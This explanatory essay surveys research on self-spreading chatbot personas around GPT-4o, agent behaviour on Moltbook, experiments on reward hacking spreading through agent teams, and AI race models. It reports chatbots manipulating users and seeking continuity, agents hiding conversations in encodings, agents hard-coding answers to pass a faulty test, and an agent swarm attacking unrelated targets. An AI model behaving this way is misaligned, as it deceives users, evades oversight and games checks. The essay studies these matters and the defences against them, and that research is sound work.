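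The dates are uncertain too. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March, and on 10 April it began letting ChatGPT draw on past chats. In late April it released another update, which it soon withdrew because the model flattered users too much. Lopez thinks the March update is a more likely cause than the flattering version, which many people blamed, because the burst began before the other two changes. But her dates depend partly on what users wrote weeks afterwards. The burst could also have happened without a software change, if a few popular posts taught many people at once how to call up a persona.

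The style was older. One commenter on Lopez's post had been collecting similar passages in which language models wrote about their own awareness, including one from 2023. Lopez replied that the sequence of awakening, posting and recruiting was new, even if its elements were not.

Chat logs show what the chatbots contributed better than Reddit posts do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who challenged a chatbot's claims to sentience with articles and the views of acquaintances. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that discovering its secret had put the user in danger. The false belief therefore came partly from the chatbot. But the study covers people already caught in delusional spirals, so it cannot show how often ordinary conversations go this way.

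### Four loops

The first loop runs inside one user's chats. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so if the conversation already contains a mystical character and an admiring user, the model is likely to produce more of the same. The user's next reply then adds to it. This loop used to end with the chat unless the user pasted old text into a new one. Once ChatGPT could draw on past chats, a persona could return without any pasting, and users credited the memory feature for this. One commenter on Lopez's post had carried a persona over by hand, by asking the chatbot to condense it into a short text. That text brought back much the same character in models from several companies, though models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it.

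Copying between users forms the second loop. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for messages to spread between AI agents. If a message takes hold in each agent it reaches with probability p, it spreads when each affected agent reaches more than 1/p others. The same arithmetic should hold for people. If one reader in 500 tries a seed, gets a persona and posts a seed in turn, each post must reach more than 500 new readers for the number of posts to grow. A dedicated forum raises p by gathering receptive readers, but it may soon run out of new ones.

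The third loop runs through OpenAI. In a description quoted by Willison, OpenAI says it updates GPT-4o by having the model write answers, rating them with several reward signals, and training the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Where those signals reflect users' approval, a warm or flattering manner can grow stronger from one version to the next, much as Facebook's engagement target favoured provocative posts. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, reports that people who tested the flattering April version came back more often. If that is right, return visits alone would have given OpenAI a reason to keep it.

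Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested what repeated training of this kind does. They gave small models a trait such as "bliss", an effusive mystical tone with talk of the Spiral and the Flame. In each round, they trained a model to prefer the latest version's answers to the original model's. Bliss grew when each round continued from the last, and some runs ended at an extreme, but traits mostly did not grow when each round started from the original model. No users took part, and the researchers assumed a steady preference for the newer answers, so the experiment does not show whether people have that preference.

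In the fourth loop, text that users post online becomes training data for later models. Many of the manifestos Lopez read were openly meant to do this. Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is a precedent, as its instructions leaked and circulated widely. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes 4,536 fables that 12 models wrote under three sets of instructions, including Sydney's. The collection is meant to help researchers trace how the persona carries over to other models. Sydney's instructions describe the persona in some detail, so a model could imitate it partly from the prompt.

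Roe and colleagues also tested this route by training successive models on documents that their predecessors had written. They counted a trait as growing if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which happened in only 12 of 270 runs. In most of the others, the trait held steady or faded, and where it grew, the text tended to become less coherent. Their training was many orders of magnitude smaller than a company's, but the result suggests that the fourth loop is more likely to preserve a persona than to strengthen it.

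### The text as the thing that replicates

Lopez regarded the persona as the agent in these cases and the language model as the material it runs on. *Persona Parasitology* (Douglas, 2026), a February 2026 post, explores what would follow from taking the comparison with parasites seriously. Biologists would first want to know what is being copied. Douglas's answer is a pattern of text that can pass through both people and models, and he treats the persona as a symptom of that pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a virus.

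By copying seeds, users can select text that spreads well without meaning to, and without the text or any chatbot representing spreading as a goal. Suppose 100 users post slightly different seeds. Ninety-five have little effect, but the other five reliably produce a persona that asks its user to share the prompt. After a few rounds of copying, most seeds in circulation will descend from those five.

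A persona's good intentions are therefore little reassurance, because the text behind a gentle and sincere persona could still spread aggressively and harm its users. Douglas adds that users may give more help to personas that appear to suffer, so selection could favour expressions of distress whether or not anything is suffering.

How much harm a text can do to its users and still spread should depend on its route:

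| Route | What the user must do for the text to spread | Harm compatible with spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Private relationship | Keep returning for weeks or months | Little |
| Posts and forums | Stay well enough to post and to persuade others | More, though a visible breakdown may either repel readers or attract attention |
| Training data for later models | Upload the text once | A great deal |
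| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit set by the user's condition |

Douglas therefore expects a persona that gets its user to post constantly to do more harm than one that stays in a private relationship. The argument concerns only how much harm a route of spread permits. Ruining the person who uploads a manifesto does not help the manifesto spread, so harm need not increase just because spreading no longer depends on that person's health.

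Selection also requires that copies inherit the differences between seeds, and they may not. A commenter on Lopez's post compared the personas to prion disease, in which a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold in a way they were already capable of. A seed might likewise trigger something already latent in the model and pass on almost no information. Lopez's own observations give this some support. GPT-4o produced Spiral Personas without any seed, and some users were upset to find what they took for their private insights in strangers' posts. If most of the content comes from the model, changing the seed will change the persona little, and selection among seeds will have little effect.

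### The predictions at the end of 2026

Douglas made four predictions that later evidence could count against:

1. Within about a year, personas would divide into distinct types suited to different routes and kinds of user.
2. Features that help a text spread, such as seeking continuity and advocating AI rights, would persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols would be more likely to drift.
3. If companies tried to suppress the personas, subtler ones would appear within months.
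4. Cases would divide into nearly harmless and severe, with fewer in between.

The first had a deadline of late 2026. If personas still looked much alike then, Douglas would count that as evidence against strong selection. Nobody appears to have published the survey that would settle this, but comments on the post give rough impressions of how common the personas still are. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI risk estimated that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Another commenter, apparently Lopez, went back to the original cases in December 2025 and found about half still active.

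Both estimates suggest a decline, though neither comes from a systematic count. Douglas had warned that if the phenomenon stayed small, there might be too few rounds of copying for distinct types to appear. The decline therefore leaves the first prediction mostly untested. But it does suggest that the texts had not adapted to newer models well enough to maintain their numbers, which is some evidence against strong selection.

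Papadopoulos and colleagues provide laboratory evidence on the second prediction. They had AI agents meet briefly in a chain, each passing a message to the next. Only files carried over between meetings. Some messages changed in content but continued to spread just as well. For example, a message about the dominance of American technology became one about the type of computer the agents ran on. This fits Douglas's view that a text's ability to spread need not depend on its message.

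The details fit less well. A message advocating AI rights lost its position on rights within a few steps but kept its image of a chain of minds, although Douglas expected advocacy to outlast imagery. Words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes" also kept appearing, whatever the message was about. The researchers suggest that models may associate such language with the spread of ideas. If so, the mystical style is less arbitrary than Douglas assumed. But a language model wrote the variants they tested, so the words may reflect that model's usual wording. The test chain also contained no people, who may pass on different things.

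On the third prediction, a brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Suppression therefore looks fairly easy for now, at least among agents whose owners want to prevent the spread, though someone who wants a persona will not add the warning. Testing the fourth prediction would require records of how users fared over time, which neither Lopez's search nor the later impressions provide. Better evidence on messages between AI systems could come from places such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

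### Withdrawal, protest and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers had needed more time to switch models for work such as generating creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The protest thus became part of the third loop by influencing the style of later models.

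The reprieve was only partial, as OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed in September that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because it includes free users, who had no access to it.

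A second wave of protest followed. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". This time OpenAI retired the model on the planned date.

Lopez suspected that GPT-4o had helped to inspire the first campaign. Nothing the protesters wrote suggests that they needed such help. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed personal attachment to the model, 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both. Some users mourned a named companion, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

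Lai also found claims about users' rights in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of posts that did not. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", the share was 52%. The language of grief and friendship showed no such pattern. This suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model turned some private disappointment into a political demand, though a comparison of posts at one moment cannot prove it. The posts came from 381 accounts, whose owners may not resemble the many users who said nothing.

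A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), found a similar mixture of motives. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and classified them using GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. Of all posts clear enough to classify, only 2% were mainly about moving to an alternative.

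That last figure distinguishes the campaign from the cases Lopez described. Users in those cases often moved their personas to other companies' models, sometimes at the chatbot's suggestion. Most #Keep4o posters seem to have regarded their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they had little reason to make the portable files that would have helped a persona spread.

Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 emotionally difficult conversations and scoring 2,100 answers. The three models' empathy scores did not differ significantly. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis, but their advice was less safe. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis in the early exchanges, while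 GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users noticed a real change but mistook it for a loss of empathy. Their test only partly supports this, because GPT-5-mini is smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default, and preset conversations cannot reproduce months of shared history. A user may miss a particular companion even if its successor is just as empathetic with new users.

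### Persona, text or user

One could read these events as the work of personas, the spread of a text without aims, or people acting on their own attachments. Lopez thought the most likely explanation was mostly unplanned parasitism through human-like personas that were not usually malicious.

The best evidence that the persona is an agent is that some exchanges look purposeful. Lopez found two chatbots that had switched to an encoding their users could not easily read and kept discussing their plans. A persona in one long chat may well count as a modest agent. To call all the similar personas one larger agent, we would need to see them respond together when something blocked them. Similar conversations can arise without any common plan, because language models have learned from much fiction about secretive, self-aware machines.

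In a comment on Lopez's post, the writer nostalgebraist objected that describing the text as an infection leaves out what its readers believe. Describing Christianity as a text that makes its hosts build large halls and read it aloud would similarly leave out that Christians think it is true. Someone who believes that a sentient being is in danger has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf. Another commenter replied that a text can spread well whether or not its claims are true. Nostalgebraist agreed, but said that we cannot predict which texts will spread without knowing why readers choose to pass them on.

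Lopez answered that a parasite can do harm even when its host has good motives, and that the personas had also fed users' sense of their own importance. Other commenters thought users had often felt important before the personas appeared. The chat logs are consistent with both views, since a chatbot can strengthen a belief it did not start.

The four questions give different results for each reading:

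| | Persona as agent | Text as replicator | Users acting on attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which loop holds it together? | Chat history and memory | Copying between users | Conversations with the chatbot and with other users |
| Does it survive replacement? | It can survive a change of model if the user carries it over, but not the user's departure | It survives the loss of individual users, but seems to depend heavily on GPT-4o | The campaign did not depend on any one user, and posts continued after the retirement |
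| Does it adapt? | Untested outside single chats | Only through selection among copies, with little sign of it so far | Yes, people turned to protest when OpenAI removed the model |
| Does it predict more? | It predicts pleas for continuity, but so does the models' training on fiction | It predicts distinct types and different levels of harm by route, both still unconfirmed | It predicts grief, demands for choice and resistance to substitutes |

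None of these is clearly a control loop. OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o were the closest thing to a test. Lopez had found that most large models could sustain a Spiral Persona once a user had one, so an agent or a well-adapted text could have moved to another model when GPT-4o, its main host, was withdrawn. Instead, the personas seem to have become less common. Users campaigned against both withdrawals, successfully in August and unsuccessfully in February, but their own attachment to the model is enough to explain both campaigns.

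## Populations of AI agents: a social network and a set of experiments

Spiral Personas relied on people to carry them from one chat to another, but on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people were only meant to watch. The site opened in late January 2026 and works like Reddit, with agents posting in topic-based communities and commenting and voting on one another's posts. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model use its owner's files and messaging apps. Once its owner tells it to join Moltbook, an agent regularly fetches a checklist from the site and works through it, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or posting.

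Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and inventing a secret language. Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops* quotes a complaint that "humans used us as slaves" from a thread titled "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge". Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". At the time, it was unclear whether the agents were doing this unprompted and whether they were influencing one another at all.

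### Human-like statistics, little mutual influence

In some respects the agents behave like a human crowd. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. As on human sites, most posts attracted little attention, a few attracted a great deal, and interest faded with time. A ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Votes were the main exception. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many.

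Such patterns are weak evidence of a society, because different processes can produce the same pattern. For example, De Marzo and colleagues found that on both Reddit and Moltbook, discussions that are deep for their size tend to be narrow. This could happen because replies prompt further replies in a branching conversation. On Moltbook, it happened because the longest chain of replies was typically three comments, however large the discussion, so new comments only made the discussion wider.

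To find out whether agents influence one another, researchers have to follow individual agents over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) did this with data up to 8 February. The researchers divided each agent's posts into successive batches and checked whether the next batch was closer in meaning to the posts that had earned the most votes than to those that had earned the fewest. Any such tendency was no stronger than when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either.

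They also looked for leaders by ranking agents each day by how much attention they received from other agents that also received attention. Only a handful stood out on any day, and they were different agents on different days. Finally, they published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which did not agree with each other.

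These results cover less than two weeks, when most agents had only just joined. The questions may have gone unanswered because most posts received little attention, rather than because the agents lacked shared opinions. A measure of average meaning would also miss a narrow change, such as one agent learning a trick from another.

Much of what the agents did followed from the site's instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared activity before and after changes to the files that agents fetch. On 8 February the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, and their average number of actions that day fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March it told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and posts fell by 48%. Gentler guidance had less effect. The March instructions also made replying to comments on one's own posts the first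 priority, but agents still took part in only about 13% of the threads they had started over the four days of data that followed. The site's operators could thus change how the whole population behaved by editing a file, much as Facebook could by changing its formula.

### How "The Moltbook Illusion" separated people from programs

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argued that people had staged most of the behaviour that made headlines. The method relies on timing. Agents were supposed to check the site about every four hours, so an agent left to itself should post at regular intervals, while a person who steps in to prompt it will disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

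coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but give a coefficient above 1. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people:

| Coefficient | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts with five or more posts |
|---|---|---|
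| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Influenced by people | 54.8% |

The other 82% of accounts had posted too seldom to classify.

This method probably mistakes many automated accounts for human-influenced ones. An agent decides at each check whether to post. If it posts at half of its checks, chosen at random, its coefficient will be about 0.7, which Li would class as unclear. A bigger problem is that Moltbook changed the interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the study. An agent that posted at every check for five days before and five days after the change would have a coefficient of about 1.2, and Li would class it as human-influenced even though no person had influenced its posting.

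Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study. Most of these accounts were plainly automated, since they typically acted every few minutes or even seconds. This confirms that automated accounts can have irregular timing too. The figures aren't exactly comparable with Li's because they include comments, whereas Li counted only posts.

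Li's main check on the method was a shutdown in early February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 88% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that people came back first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a high share of regular accounts after the restart to automated agents coming back before people did. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. Li and colleagues recorded nearly 20,000 active agents on 2 February, when the site was offline according to those times. The shutdown therefore gives the method little support.

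Li also traced six viral themes to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. Only four of the six original accounts could be classified, three as irregular and one as unclear. Since only 15% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous account about half the time. Li adds that most of the themes became much rarer after the restart, as we would expect if they had depended on people. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to suggestions in the site's instructions, declined more than Crustafarianism did.

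Other sources provide better evidence of human involvement. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent through the exposed system behind the site. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. In Li's own sample, four accounts wrote about a third of the comments, almost all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

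People therefore drove much of the striking behaviour, though we can't determine how much with the timing method. As those four accounts illustrate, a script can post with perfect regularity while a person decides everything it posts, so even a reliable test for automation would not show who chose the content.

### The site after the excitement

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its two founders, according to the Associated Press's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026). The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* reports that a Meta executive said existing users could keep using the site for the time being. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. By early October the site was still receiving roughly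 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were becoming active each day.

Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by a Brazilian magazine, found that ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts it sampled from June to September. During the viral phase, the ten most active accounts had written 6%. Posts that mentioned consciousness or existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1% of the sample, while posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. Because so few accounts wrote half the posts, this shift may reflect what a few owners wanted rather than a change in the population's interests. The concentration also does not show that leaders have emerged, because an account can post constantly without influencing anyone.

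### A test that honest code could not pass

On Moltbook, nobody controls which agents read which posts, so it is hard to tell whether one agent's behaviour causes another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, controlled this exposure in 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design and analysis fixed in advance. Reward hacking is earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The experiments involved 20,111 AI agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

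Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code, one of which contained a wrong answer. For example, if the task were to add two numbers, a test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code would fail this test. An agent could pass it by adding a line that returned 5 whenever both inputs were 2, but the instructions forbade such special cases and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem.

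In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because of the faulty test, the check accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, although the record was still empty and they had no teammate to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they received this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it. The sentence did not permit cheating, and the instructions still included the rule against it.

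Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. These teams had produced their own records, so agents may have seen more cheats on problems that invited cheating anyway. To rule this out, Vaid also planted cheats in the record and varied their number:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
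|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These three are OpenAI models, and most of the experiments used the first. By contrast, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

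A teammate's cheat seems to encourage cheating both by suggesting that it is allowed and by showing how to do it. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating without showing any method, and a working cheat with no author or label raised cheating among single agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that earlier acceptance made the approach acceptable, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what caused its behaviour. Changing only the label on the same cheat gives better evidence that acceptance matters, and agents were much more likely to copy the cheat when it was labelled "accepted".

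Some agents carried the habit to a new problem. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). The habit therefore seems to depend mostly on the text of the conversation, which a new agent does not receive.

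### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Overall, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Most of the first cheats must have arisen independently of the planted cheater, because it had only six neighbours and 11% is about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network. Seeing honest code fail may have been one cause. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

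On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so exposure to a cheat is not always enough to spread it. The evidence that cheating can spread through a large network therefore comes from only one programming problem. The experiments with small teams used more problems, but all were programming tasks with one faulty test.

### What reduced the cheating

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it still cheated. When there was no reviewer and the record only labelled a cheat as rejected, most agents copied it. Even when agents know that code was rejected, they can still learn from it how to pass the faulty test.

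Other measures had very different effects, all with gpt-5.6-luna:

| Measure | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Removing the sentence about acceptance | 96% | 81% |
| A note in the record from an honest agent that had stopped | 96% | 93% |
| One warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |
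| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

The warnings named the faulty test and repeated the rule. They worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was recorded as accepted. A message in which the cheater endorsed its own method made no difference.

Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests hidden from the agents, and making sure that warnings reach the team before anything is accepted. Perhaps honest agents should also be able to reverse an acceptance. In a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), which Vaid discusses, agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, though Vaid has not tested this. All these proposals change what agents learn from the record, whereas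 institutional rules would also set consequences for agents that break them.

### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Copying a cheat is like following a social norm, because in both cases agents do what the group seems to accept. Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found that whether a language model obeys a rule depends partly on what happens to its peers. Norms can also form when no one has set a rule and no option is better than another.

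In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired LLM agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. Both agents gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group. One name still came to dominate the whole population.

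Some names won more often than others, even when agents with no history showed no preference between them. Small differences in how agents reacted to successes and failures had added up to a group bias. Testing one agent's first choice could not reveal this bias, so it is a clearer case of emergence than the spread of cheating among Vaid's agents, any of which could cheat alone.

An established convention also has a simple control loop. If 20 of an agent's 23 possible partners use one name, an agent that chooses another will usually lose points and has a reason to switch back. But when the researchers added a committed minority that always used a different name, a large enough minority could bring the rest over to that name. Each member gained from matching the others, but the population as a whole had no interest in which name it used.

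### Contagion and collective agency

Moltbook easily passes one of the four tests for emergent agency, because it continued after losing most of its early participants. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of agents with at least five actions had become inactive by the end of their 40-day study, while posting continued. The site's software and the owners who run agents on it keep it going. There is no sign that the population steers towards any outcome when something disturbs it.

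Cryptocurrency posts come closest to an exception. After Moltbook banned them from its main community on 14 February, their number there fell by 83%. Later that month the site loosened its rules on following other agents and began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before a post became visible. In the following week, cryptocurrency made up 53% of the community's posts, up from 15%. A collective agent might get round a ban like this, but so might many owners acting separately in the hope of making money from the posts.

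In Vaid's teams, one accepted cheat leads to others, which enter the record and encourage still more. But nothing seems to restore cheating once it is disrupted. Two warnings nearly ended it, and the agents did not try to revive it. What each agent had read also predicts its behaviour well, so describing cheating as the team's aim would add nothing.

The experiments still expose a weakness in how companies test AI models. A developer that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might have judged it fairly safe to use in teams. Developers could easily improve the test by giving a single agent the kind of record that a team might produce, since planted records were enough to cause most of the cheating. They would first have to run real teams to learn what such records contain. Even then, the test would show only how each member reacts to the others' work. Researchers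 looking for a collective aim would need to block one way of cheating and see whether the team as a whole found another, or look for coordination that no member's behaviour explains, as Riedl did with groups of language models that guess numbers together.

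## The race among AI companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, but their companies kept building more capable models. The race may therefore be the kind of process Critch described, which continues to its conclusion no matter who takes part.

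### What keeps the companies racing

Training a leading model costs a great deal, and investors fund it because they expect growth. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's AI company raised $20 billion in one round, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies use the money to buy computing power, which lets them build better models, and better models help them raise more money. Customers and staff add to this loop. Inc. Russia points out that a company that delays a model can lose customers and its technical lead. A company in the lead also finds it easier to hire the people who could keep it there.

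Governments that fear foreign rivals form another loop, since each one's efforts give the other a reason to try harder. President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described the same call as an attempt to curb China's AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

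AI models also speed up the research that produces their successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names this as the main reason progress had become drastically faster since the summer. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead attributes its steep progress in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

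All these loops strengthen the race, and none of them requires anybody to want one.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up. Their model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
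- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams cut safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

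s = µ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if this is more than 1

With three teams, full enmity and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, all three choose complete safety.

When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses its safety according to its lead over the second. If the lead is small, it takes few precautions. For µ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

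| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge usually make the race more dangerous. But extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. For example, when the importance of skill (µ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When µ and e are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

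Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weaker teams take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants competed in a simple race and falling behind led to unsafe choices.

### Which assumptions fit 2026

The basic trade-off fits the race among AI companies well. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Enmity also seems high, at least between countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants a slowdown but insists that it must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

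In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but in reality any company's AI can. Amodei's essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI platform Hugging Face. It also mentions less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

The model also has a single finish line, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. Real companies release a series of AI systems and can react to their rivals. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

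When two AI firms both race ahead of safety research, their profits grow faster than if they both keep pace with it. Fudenberg and Koh show that two self-interested firms can keep to the safe pace permanently only if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least as large as the extra yearly growth. For example, if racing would add 5 percentage points a year to profit growth, it would also have to carry a disaster risk of at least about 5% a year to keep them at the safe pace.

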